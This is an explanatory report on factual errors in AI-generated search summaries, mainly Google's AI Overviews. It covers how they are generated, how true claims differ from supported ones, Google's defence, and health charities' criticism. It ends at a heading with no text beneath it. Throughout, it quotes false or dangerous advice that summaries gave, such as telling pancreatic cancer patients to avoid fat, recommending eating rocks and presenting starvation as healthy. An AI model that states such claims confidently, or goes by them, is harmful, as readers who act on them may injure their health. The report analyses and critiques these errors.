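# False claims mixed with accurate facts in AI-generated search summaries

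## How AI search summaries are made and what can be wrong with them

An AI search summary is a short text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, usually with links to web pages. The version most people see is Google's AI Overviews, which appears above the ordinary results. Google launched it in the United States in May 2024 and in Italy in March 2025, according to *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google* (Toniolo, 2026), published by the Italian fact-checking site Facta. By June 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

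Most people who see an AI search summary did not ask for one. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the summaries as a core feature that users cannot turn off, although they can pick a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many readers may not realize a machine wrote the answer.

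For years before AI Overviews, Google put answers at the top of the page as featured snippets, which are passages quoted from one web page. A snippet can mislead if the page is wrong or the quotation leaves out something important. The wording of an AI Overview may not appear on any web page, so errors can also arise when the summary is written.

### One query, step by step

In its advice to website owners, Google uses the search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" as an example.

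The system first determines whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says the summary should add something to the ordinary results and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to withhold summaries on explicit or dangerous topics, sometimes on breaking news, and on odd searches for which the web has few good pages (it calls these "data voids"). It doesn't publish its thresholds, so outsiders have to infer the rule by running searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how", like the lawn query.

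Longer questions produce overviews even more often. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google, half of them longer than 30 words, and got an overview for 96.4%. People who type a full question about a symptom can therefore expect a summary nearly every time, whatever the average for all searches.

Next the system fetches pages. Google's guide for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, describes this stage and the later ones, and Schwartz (2026) sets out the steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The system checks that the ranked results for the query are relevant and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may then run further searches, a technique called query fan-out. For the lawn query, Google gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "how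 to prevent weeds in lawn" as likely examples. One short answer can therefore combine material from pages that address different questions. It can also use pages the searcher would not have seen. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

A customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the text. It draws on documents fetched for the query, whereas an ordinary chatbot may rely on what it learned in training. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Grounding leaves the model less to make up, but the model still rewords, shortens and joins passages from several pages, and a joined sentence can end up matching none of them. A typical overview contains about a dozen claims, or factual assertions that can each be checked separately.

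Finally, the model cites pages that support what it has written, a step Google calls corroboration. The system then picks which links to display, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. Half of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had eight links or more. Each link reflects an automatic judgment that a page supports the text, though readers may mistake it for a footnote because it looks like one. Google lists further checks that its systems run before the answer appears. Agnoli and colleagues found no links in 327 of the 3,481 overviews they retrieved.

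### AI Mode and the rival answer engines

AI Mode is the part of Google Search that gives a longer, model-written answer to every query except some that Google thinks links would serve better. It began in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment. It has its own tab, takes follow-up questions, and runs many related searches at once. Google warned that the same query would probably produce a different answer with different links than in AI Overviews, because AI Mode used more advanced models. Google also conceded that AI Mode "may misinterpret web content or miss context" and could, in rare cases, confidently present something inaccurate, which is usually called hallucination.

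Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. AI Mode had by then passed a billion monthly users, though EconoTimes notes that Google has not disclosed how many of them also count as users of AI Overviews. But AI Mode made up only 6.8% of the searches that the analytics firm Similarweb tracked in October, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

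Microsoft's Copilot, the start-up Perplexity and OpenAI's ChatGPT search work on the same principle of fetching pages and writing answers from them, but they use different models and find pages in different ways. The main difference for the reader is that people choose to use a chatbot, while an AI Overview appears in the search results of someone who may only have wanted a list of links. Audience figures are hard to compare because ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 include people using it for any purpose, and Google counts users by the month.

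### Truth and support

It is easy to confuse whether a claim in a summary is true with whether it is supported. A claim is supported if the pages cited by the summary state it or clearly imply it. A claim can be true, supported, both or neither, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples below come from Xu and colleagues, and the one about the rock comes from Toniolo.

| | The cited pages support it | The cited pages do not support it |
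|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reports the same award. | An overview gives the current temperature from Google's weather feed. The cited weather page has since updated and shows another figure. |
| **False** | A Berkeley geologist recommends eating one small rock a day. The advice is a joke from the satirical site *The Onion*. | Artemis II orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, it will not enter lunar orbit. |

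A check for support would pass the rock claim, provided the summary linked to a page carrying the joke, and would flag the temperature claim. A study's percentage of "unsupported" claims is therefore not an error rate. A high rate of support doesn't guarantee good answers either. Agnoli and colleagues graded health overviews on both measures and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text. Noisy grading may have hidden a relationship, since the software that judged support agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. Still, the result gives no reason to use one measure in place of the other.

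Unsupported claims are either contradicted by a cited page or unmentioned in all of them. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview stating that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. The cited pages named the festival's own website and the reseller StubHub, among others, but none mentioned AXS. The claim may well be correct, but readers would have to check other sources to find out. In another case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found no such instruction on any of the cited pages.

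A claim in a summary may be true even if a cited page contradicts it, because the page may be wrong. Cited pages also sometimes disagree with each other. One source cited by an AI overview gave 2023 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, and another gave 2024.

Judging whether a claim is supported requires only the summary and its cited pages, but judging whether it is true requires an answer established some other way, such as a list of points that physicians have drawn up in advance. In either case, there are usually too many claims for people to read, so researchers leave most of the judging to a second language model, called a checker model, which can also be wrong.

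### A half-true sentence

The full sentence in the Artemis II example, which Xu and colleagues record as "Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon", was partly true. Artemis II, NASA's flight around the Moon in April 2026, did carry a crew, but it did not orbit the Moon. According to a cited page, the craft would not "even go into lunar orbit" and the plan was to loop around the Moon.

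To orbit the Moon, a spacecraft must fire its engine to slow down so that lunar gravity can capture it, then fire again to leave. On a loop like Artemis II's, it swings behind the Moon once, and gravity bends its path back toward Earth. A student who repeated the overview's version would get the basic plan of the mission wrong.

Readers may believe the false claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon because it follows a fact they already know. Most people who searched for the mission had probably heard that there were astronauts aboard. They read that first, find it correct, and have some reason to trust what follows. The phrase "that orbits the Moon" describes a mission already under discussion, so it reads as background rather than as a claim to question. It is also close to the truth, since the craft did go around the Moon and earlier crewed missions did orbit it.

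A quick look at the source might not help much either. A reader who follows the link will find the right mission, the right destination and a crew, and could easily stop there. To catch the mistake, they would have to reach the passage about lunar orbit and notice that it conflicts with the overview. Xu and colleagues say of contradicted claims in general that someone who reads only the overview has no way to detect the conflict. An entirely false sentence would be less likely to mislead, because a reader with a little knowledge could notice something wrong.

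The sentence can also be counted in two ways. The audit treated it as one claim and marked it incorrect. But it makes two claims that can be checked separately, that the mission had a crew and that it orbited the Moon, and only one of them is true. Both ways of counting are honest, but the percentage of wrong claims depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the text.

### Kinds of error

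A false claim in a search summary may be fabricated by the system or copied from a source. A claim is fabricated if none of the sources the system used makes it. The lunar orbit claim seems to be fabricated, since the cited pages described a flyby, but the model may have drawn on pages that Google did not display. Other false claims were already on the web, and the system repeated them. Soon after the launch in 2024, an overview suggested adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Toniolo traces answers of this sort to comments on the discussion site Reddit and to *The Onion*. To avoid the glue error, the system needed to recognize a joke or choose another page, and better writing by the model would not have helped.

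A summary can also combine true facts into a false statement about someone. If a summary about a local builder includes the criminal record of another man with the same name, every detail may be accurate and properly sourced, but the summary still attributes the record to the wrong man.

A harmful claim is a false or misleading one that could injure a reader who acts on it, or the person it is about, wherever the claim came from. The ideas of swallowing glue and rocks both came from web pages and could hurt someone, while the fabricated orbit is unlikely to injure anybody. Agnoli and colleagues used grading rules written by physicians, which took eight points off an answer that recommended a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

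A summary with no false claims can still be inadequate because of missing content, which is a warning, condition or step that a good answer would include. Checking the summary sentence by sentence will not reveal the omission. Missing content is an obvious risk in answers to medical questions, and Agnoli and colleagues score it separately, under completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and symptoms for which a patient should see a doctor.

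Studies use "omission" to mean different things. Researchers often use it for missing content, as Agnoli and colleagues do when they write that an earlier audit found safeguards "omitted" from answers about baby care. Xu and colleagues label a claim "Omitted" when it is in the summary but absent from the cited pages. They also use "omission" for facts that their own software failed to extract from an overview, which is an error in their measurement rather than in Google's overview. From here on, an "unmentioned claim" is a claim that no cited page addresses, whatever label a study gives it, and "missing content" is anything a good answer would have included but the summary lacks.

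## Google's case that errors are rare and mostly come from the web

Within two weeks of the American launch in May 2024, people were sharing screenshots of AI Overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. Google replied on May 30 with a blog post, *AI Overviews*, and conceded that some of the answers were real and wrong. But it argued that such errors were rare, that its system seldom makes things up, and that bad answers usually come from misunderstanding a question or a page, or from a lack of good pages on the subject. Google has since repeated most of this argument, which is stronger than the screenshots suggest.

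### The glue and the rocks

Google used the rock answer as its main example. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, which makes it a data void. However, a geological software company had republished the joke from *The Onion* on its website, and the system found that page, repeated its advice and linked to it.

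On Google's account, the system correctly linked its text to sources. The failure came earlier, when it answered a nonsensical question and took a joke seriously. The joke may have been harder to detect because it was republished on a geology company's site, which looks like a reasonable source on rocks.

The glue answer came from a discussion forum. Google described the material behind answers of this kind as sarcastic or "troll-y", but defended forums in general as a source of first-hand information. That defense is fair, since someone whose dishwasher shows an obscure error code may get more help from another owner than from the manufacturer. A search engine that excluded all forums would lose that help.

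Google also warned that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. It said those overviews never appeared and encouraged anyone who came across such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But Google was changing the system at the time, so an answer that no longer appears may still have been shown earlier, and only Google has the records. Still, the warning is a good reason not to estimate an error rate from what spreads online. People share strange answers and ignore ordinary ones, and Google had noticed new nonsense searches that seemed to be aimed at producing errors.

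### Misreading and making things up

Google says AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other products built on language models might. When an overview is wrong, according to the company, it is usually because the system misinterprets the query or a nuance of language on a web page, or because the web has little good information.

Of the three causes of error, only a shortage of good information is a fault in the web. In the other two, the right pages may exist, but the system mishandles the question or the text. Google admitted that overviews had misread web pages and presented inaccurate information in "a small number of cases", but it didn't give a count or break down the errors by cause. The idea that errors mostly come from the web fits the two best-known examples, but no published figure shows that it fits the rest.

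The distinction between misreading and hallucinating is useful to engineers because the two need different fixes. A model that invents things has to be tied more closely to its sources, while one that misreads has the right page but has to interpret it better. For the reader, either can produce a false statement that appears on no page, which is a fabricated claim in the sense used here. If the model behind the overview that put Artemis II into orbit around the Moon had a page describing a flyby, Google could call the error a misreading and a critic could call the same error a hallucination. Google's claim about hallucination therefore depends partly on its choice of words. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because they see the links but not the snippets that the model received.

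### Why Google expects few errors

Google's reasoning starts from grounding, the use of retrieved web pages to support an answer, which an ordinary chatbot may lack. An overview draws on pages that have passed through ranking and spam filters that Google has refined for more than 20 years, and it links to pages that support its text. An invented claim has to get through both stages. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes a further safeguard for AI Mode. Google trains it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to favor statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material backs up. Google gave no figures for how much this helps.

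The system also declines to answer some questions, under the rules already described on confidence, sensitive topics and data voids. Google says that AI Mode, too, shows links instead of an answer when confidence in the answer isn't high enough, and that it may also do so when a search suggests that someone is in a vulnerable situation, such as being at risk of self-harm.

Withholding low-confidence answers can improve accuracy a lot if the confidence estimates are good. If 2% of possible overviews would contain a serious error and the system can flag half of those in advance, dropping them roughly halves the error rate and removes only 1% of the answers. The method fails when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, which is probably what happened when it recommended eating rocks. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an internal draft from June 2024 that became public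 as a court exhibit, describes high confidence as a condition in the original design, so the condition was presumably in force at the time.

Google calls searches on subjects such as health and money "Your Money or Your Life" queries. It says that it sets a higher bar for the reliability of their sources and that many of the overviews tell readers to seek expert advice or verify the information. Google thus usually tries to answer these questions more carefully rather than exclude them, which fits the finding by Agnoli and colleagues that nearly all of their health questions produced an overview.

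The last part of the case is repair. After the errors of May 2024, Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described several of them:

- It improved the detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, and it limited the use of satire and humor.
- It limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers where they could give misleading advice.
- It restricted overviews on types of query where they weren't proving helpful.
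- It refined the rules for showing overviews on health topics, and it restated its aim of not showing them for hard news.

Google says it looks for patterns and changes the system for a broad range of similar searches, so fixing one reported error can prevent others. It also removes individual overviews that break its content policies. This seems sensible for a service that answers questions nobody has asked before, but it depends partly on somebody noticing the error. The glue answer was so absurd that people shared it, whereas a reader wrongly told that Artemis II orbits the Moon has little reason to press the thumbs-down button.

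The limit on forum posts did not exclude them entirely. In its current guide for website owners, Google notes that AI answers can show what people say about products and services in blogs, videos and forum discussions.

### How the wording has changed

In the 2024 post, Google said it had built AI Overviews "to only show information that is backed up by top web results". The June draft kept the word "only". Google dropped it from the matching sentence in its March 2025 explainer, but repeated the promise further down with "only" included and "high-quality results" instead of "top web results". The May 2025 version repeats the promise in the same way, so the missing word is weak evidence of a change in policy. Google also stopped writing that overviews generally don't "make things up", but it kept the claim that they generally don't hallucinate as other systems might.

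Google's position on news changed more. In May 2024 it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. By March 2025 it said only that overviews "may not appear" for current events and breaking stories. Two months later it omitted that sentence and a similar one about AI Mode. The omission removed a commitment that outsiders could have checked, though it doesn't prove that overviews on breaking news became more common. The Artemis II overview came from trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran around the time of the flight.

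Google's newest description dates from November 2026. The steps Schwartz quotes from it, including grounding and corroboration, describe a procedure but don't guarantee that every sentence will have support. Google also describes the checks it runs before showing an answer, its ongoing evaluation, and what website owners can do if an answer misattributes their content.

Google warns ordinary users more bluntly, stating on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advising them to check important information in more than one place. This is consistent with a claim that errors are rare, since even a very low error rate produces many errors across billions of searches. But Google's case then depends on how often errors occur, and Google needs figures to support it.

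Google is stricter with other publishers. In October 2026 it told website owners to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it, according to *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (MediaPost, 2026) reports Google's reason, which is that generative models predict a likely sequence of words and do not retrieve facts. Google could reply that AI Overviews do retrieve pages, and that its whole case depends on this difference. That is reasonable up to a point, but a model of the same general kind still writes the sentences, and nobody can review them by hand when the system produces them in response to a search.

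### One in seven million

According to the 2024 post, Google found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. This is the rate of policy violations, not the overall error rate.

Google describes a violation as an overview with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". An overview that gives the wrong year for a film or the wrong path for a spacecraft around the Moon doesn't break that policy. Such errors could appear in a tenth of all overviews without changing the violation rate. An overview can also break the policy without containing anything false, for example by being obscene. The rate therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for factual errors. Google also didn't say whether it counted well-known mistakes as violations, such as the advice to eat glue, which sounds potentially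 harmful.

The phrase "unique queries" appears to mean that each distinct search counts once, however many people enter it. A harmful overview on a query that 100,000 people typed would add one violation to the total, the same as an overview that one person saw. The rate is therefore not the chance that a given search will return a harmful answer, which could be higher or lower.

The figure also covers only violations that Google "found", so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Google mentioned it while describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports, and didn't explain whether it had also examined a random sample of overviews. A random sample would make the figure much more informative, though it would need to be enormous to establish a rate this low.

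The number is also old, dating from when the full launch was about two weeks old and limited to the United States. By May 2025 the feature had reached 200 countries and 40 languages, according to the trade site PPC Land, which still cited the 2024 rate in an August 2026 explainer. Google has also changed the underlying technology, most recently with an update called Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026. The figure is decent evidence that Google was finding very few flagrantly harmful or obscene overviews in the first weeks, but it supports little else.

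In the same post, Google also said its tests showed that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Accuracy is the relevant measure, but Google did not publish either accuracy rate, the test questions, or its definition of an accurate answer. The definition could make a large difference. Suppose each claim in either feature has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. A snippet with three claims would then contain at least one false claim about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³), and an overview with a dozen claims would do so about 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²). Overviews would contain an error nearly four times as often, even though the two features were equally accurate per claim.

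### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test several parts of Google's case by running searches, including its rule about withholding overviews. Xu and colleagues found that overviews appeared markedly less often on politically sensitive topics, which suggests that Google withholds them on some subjects. They could not determine exactly which subjects the rule covers.

The evidence on source quality partly favors Google. Xu and colleagues gave each website a numerical credibility score and found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results for the same search. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad categories, had found the opposite. The newer study deserves more weight because its method can distinguish between sites within a category, though it covered only American searches. But many of the cited sites were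 missing from the first page, so "top web results" is a loose description of them.

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in AI summaries were unsupported by the cited pages, and that the credibility of those pages had little to do with whether a claim was supported. This weakens the argument that basing summaries on reliable pages prevents errors, although the 11.0% is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

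Other parts of the case depend on Google's own data, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the violation rate, repeat the comparison with featured snippets, or confirm which screenshots were fake. Researchers can grade answers to their own test questions, but they don't know how closely those questions resemble real searches. Google could estimate how often its users see a false claim from a random sample of its search records.

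The European Union's Digital Services Act has prompted some disclosure. Google gave the European Commission a risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, and the Commission was still reviewing it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025). The act also requires large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society each year. In its own *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), Google concluded that its safeguards address the highest risks across the services it had assessed, including Search. Under newer rules, non-commercial research organizations can request internal company data to study such risks. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, made one of the first requests, about the effect of AI Overviews on media pluralism and freedom of information.

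## The critics' case that summaries put readers at risk

Google's critics in health care generally accept that AI can help patients find information. They object to AI Overviews because a reader who may be ill or frightened gets one confident answer and may act on it. British health charities made this argument in 2025. The Guardian made it widely known in January 2026 by publishing examples that charities and medical experts had judged false or misleading.

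The charities' work began in March 2025, when 70 health organizations, some of them part of the National Health Service (NHS), met online to discuss the summaries. *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* lists the errors they had noticed. The Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, compiled the report with the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support. They asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had fixed the accuracy and safety problems. British Liver Trust (2026) dates the report to May 2025, though it did not become public until January 2026.

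The Guardian ran its own health searches and showed the AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. The newspaper's main examples concerned pancreatic cancer, liver tests, vaginal cancer and mental health. All but the vaginal cancer example matched problems the charities had described eight months earlier.

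### Fat and pancreatic cancer

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect".

The pancreas produces enzymes that help digest fat. Cancer can disrupt the supply, so patients absorb less of what they eat and often lose weight. British guidance is to replace the enzymes and keep eating fat. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2025) states that patients need not avoid any food because of the disease. It advises those who have lost weight to choose foods such as full-fat milk and butter, avoid low-fat products, and take more of the replacement enzymes with fattier meals. Dorothy House's *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from a British hospice, also answers no to the common question of whether to follow a low-fat diet.

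A patient who followed the overview's advice could lose more weight and become too weak for treatment. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists believe the advice could increase the risk of dying from the disease.

The overview had some basis. People who lack the enzymes can feel pain after fatty meals, and the British Dietetic Association notes that some people need a reduced-fat diet, although most who take enzymes can eat normally. Google made a similar point in its fullest defense, in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. The company called the subject "nuanced" and said the overview discussed different types of fatty food. It also said the overview accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organization that draws on Cedars-Sinai, a medical center in Los Angeles.

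Two pages fit that description, and both warn against some fats. In *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition*, written for Johns Hopkins, Walsh says that fried, greasy and fatty foods may cause digestive trouble. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *What to Eat—and What to Avoid—When You Have Pancreatic Cancer* (2024) discourages eating a lot of fried food and saturated fat. But both also recommend olive oil, avocado, nuts and oily fish, which are all high in fat, so neither supports a general instruction to avoid high-fat food. Walsh suggests low-fat dairy as a source of protein, while Pancreatic Cancer UK steers patients who have lost weight toward full-fat milk. Even an accurate summary of the American pages could therefore have given a British patient advice that their own dietitian would dispute.

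### Normal ranges for liver tests

The search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned what The Guardian described as "masses of numbers, little context". In the charities' report, the British Liver Trust described the ranges in one such overview as accurate for adult men, but they did not allow for differences by sex, age or ethnicity. Three of the overview's references were American and one was Indian, and the trust warned that the results could differ from British norms by a factor of up to ten.

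More seriously, the overviews left out information that readers needed to understand their results. A liver function test is a collection of blood tests, and interpreting it takes more than comparing numbers with a list. Vanessa Hebditch of the trust, quoted in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, said the overviews failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Many of these patients have no symptoms until a late stage. They may receive their results without an explanation, look up the range, see that their numbers fall within it and skip a follow-up appointment. The list can also cause needless worry. According to the trust, 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver.

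### The Pap test

A search for vaginal cancer symptoms and tests produced an overview that included the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, called this "completely wrong information". According to *Vaginal and Vulvar Cancers Screening*, an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pap test does not screen for vaginal cancer, and there is no simple, reliable way to screen for it in women without symptoms.

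"Completely wrong" may be a little too strong. The US National Cancer Institute says vaginal cancer "may be found during a routine pelvic exam and Pap test", so the test can sometimes lead to a diagnosis, although a clear result doesn't rule the disease out. The overview's exact wording therefore matters, and press accounts of it differ. Search Engine Journal reports that the overview listed the Pap test among the tests for vaginal cancer, which is misleading. According to Tom's Guide, it said the test screens for the disease, which is false.

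Either version could hurt a woman with a recent clear Pap result who has unexplained bleeding or a lump. She might think she has already had the relevant test and so put off seeing a doctor.

### Psychosis and eating disorders

Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind told The Guardian that some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice". Mind's entry in the charities' report describes several such answers.

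The overviews for "hearing voices" and "psychosis" were broadly correct but pointed readers to a support service that only takes young people, and the link led to a different service. The overview for "manic episode" said that mania lasts for a week, when an episode must last at least a week to count as mania. Mind feared the mistake would lead people to avoid seeking help.

The answer to the search "I'm being spied on" focused on identifying the spy and taking the threat seriously. That would be reasonable advice for someone whose former partner had hidden a tracker in their car. But people experiencing psychosis type the same words, and Mind warned that the answer could encourage their delusions. A safer answer would have to work for both readers, because the search alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

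Another overview recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days. According to the charities' report, anything below 1,200 calories a day is considered starvation. Mind blamed the large amount of poor nutrition advice online, which an overview can pass on to someone with an eating disorder.

Mind's staff later tried again, with searches they knew people with mental health problems tend to make. They gave themselves 20 minutes. Rosie Weatherley, who manages the charity's information content, said that within two minutes she had read in an overview that starvation was healthy, and a colleague had read that her imagined stalker was real. Another colleague read that 60% of benefit claims for mental health conditions were malingering. Weatherley's account appears in the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*.

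### Google's reply and the removals

Google told The Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It said the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful, and repeated its 2024 claim that they were about as accurate as featured snippets. It later said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances.

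A cropped image can hide a caveat further down the page. This matters most for the liver overview, where the complaint was about missing context, and less for the pancreatic overview, where a caveat would have had to reverse the main advice. The clinicians' finding doesn't show how many examples were inaccurate, or which ones. It is also consistent with much of what the critics said, because a list of correct ranges can still mislead a patient.

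On January 11, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days later, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), both searches returned short excerpts from ordinary results instead. Google would not comment on individual removals. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that the change covered specific phrases rather than health searches as a whole.

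Rewording the question initially got around the removal. The Independent reported that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews, and Google said it was reviewing them. Within hours those searches also stopped producing overviews, according to Storyboard18, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode. At the end of January the British Liver Trust welcomed the changes but warned that other wordings might still bring up a misleading overview.

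Google seems to have handled the vaginal cancer search differently. When a Tom's Guide reporter tried it, an overview still appeared, but it now included the distinction about Pap tests.

### Later in 2026

Mind announced a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health in February. Mind's chief executive, Sarah Hughes, objected to "untested technology presented with a veneer of confidence" (Mind, 2026). The inquiry covers AI tools in general. Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission* schedules an interim report for January 2027 and the final one for July.

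In July, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). They found inaccurate answers and poor handling of searches by people in a mental health crisis. The rating reflects more than false statements, because the researchers also objected to the system doing homework and giving instructions for deepfakes. Google disputed the report.

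On November 2, the Patient Information Forum published an open letter from 115 organizations to the UK's minister for AI. Its summary, *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*, lists requests including minimum safety standards, priority for verified British sources, warnings that answers may be inaccurate, and monitoring of the effects on patients. The summary doesn't repeat the 2025 demand that Google suspend health overviews. The charities now appear to expect AI answers to stay and want the government to set rules for them.

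In support of the letter, Liver UK (2026), apparently the British Liver Trust under a new name, cited a figure that six in ten UK clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. The figure covers all kinds of AI and doesn't distinguish clinicians who have done this once from those who do it daily.

### Why critics blame the format

The critics argue that part of the danger comes from presenting health advice as a short, finished answer, so better fact-checking would not remove that part.

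A list of links lets readers see whether a hospital, a charity or a supplement seller is behind each page and compare several pages, whereas an overview merges the sources into one text. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that readers may treat a confident statement as an endorsement and stop taking a medicine or delay treatment. Its example is a claim that natural supplements can replace antidepressants for mild depression. It also objects that readers get this advice without choosing to consult an AI system. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 44.1% of medical queries triggered an overview, more than double the rate for all queries.

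But the links are still there, and a list of results can contain bad advice too. To show that overviews make readers worse off, critics would have to compare them with what the same people would have read without them. The charities' examples don't include that comparison.

Critics also object that summaries drop the conditions on which medical advice depends. Weatherley calls this "flattening". The pancreatic overview turned a warning about certain fats, or about fat eaten without enough enzymes, into advice to avoid high-fat foods. The liver overview gave ranges for men without saying they were for men, and the one on mania left out the words "at least". This is the strongest part of the critics' case, because readers can't tell that a condition is missing unless they already know about it. Brevity makes such mistakes more likely, but a short overview can still include the condition that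 matters most, as the revised one on vaginal cancer did.

The charities also found it "virtually impossible" to get the same answer twice, even with identical wording, and The Guardian had a similar experience. A patient may be unable to find the same advice again, and a doctor may be unable to see what the patient read. Charities can't easily confirm that an error no longer appears. The MS Society noticed by chance that an overview treated two different diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, primary progressive and secondary progressive, as successive stages. It published a page answering the question directly, after which the overview was correct. The charities' report says that correcting errors this way is not sustainable for organizations already short of resources.

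The variation in the answers is also a problem for the critics. A screenshot shows one answer to one search, and other people who typed the same words may have seen a better one.

### What selected cases can show

One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure can happen and how serious it could be. The pancreatic overview shows that dangerous advice can get past Google's stricter rules for health topics, even in an answer that cites well-known institutions.

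Selected cases can't show how often AI summaries give bad answers, because four bad answers in ten searches would make the same headline as four in ten thousand. To estimate a rate, researchers must choose the searches before seeing the answers, as Agnoli and colleagues, among others, have done for harmful health claims.

Mind's exercise is slightly more informative, because the staff found errors so quickly. Suppose four people each ran ten searches in those two minutes. If one overview in a thousand contained an error of this kind, they would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), and less than one chance in ten million of finding four. So such errors were probably not rare for the searches they tried. But the staff chose those searches to look for problems and judged the answers themselves, so the result can't be extended to health searches in general.

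The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025) describes a survey of its members. Of the 62 organizations that responded, nearly half had seen inaccuracies about their subject. This figure doesn't show how often errors appear, because an organization that had seen one error in hundreds of overviews would count the same as one that saw errors every day. Nearly one in ten, or about six organizations, said they had evidence of users affected by misinformation.

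The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, starts from experts' warnings that the errors "could" cause physical harm and concludes that the harm is "realized and ongoing", though such warnings don't show that harm has occurred. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the OECD says it doesn't represent the organization's official views.

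A lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. If a patient misses a liver appointment because an overview reassured them, the clinic will probably record only that they did not attend.

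## How accurate pages become a false summary

There are several ways a summary can be false even if every page the system retrieves is accurate. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the credibility of the sources made little difference to whether they supported the summary's claims, so better pages alone would probably not solve the problem. Outsiders can't see what went wrong inside a particular overview, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give other models a set of pages and examine what the models write.

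### A condition lost in shortening

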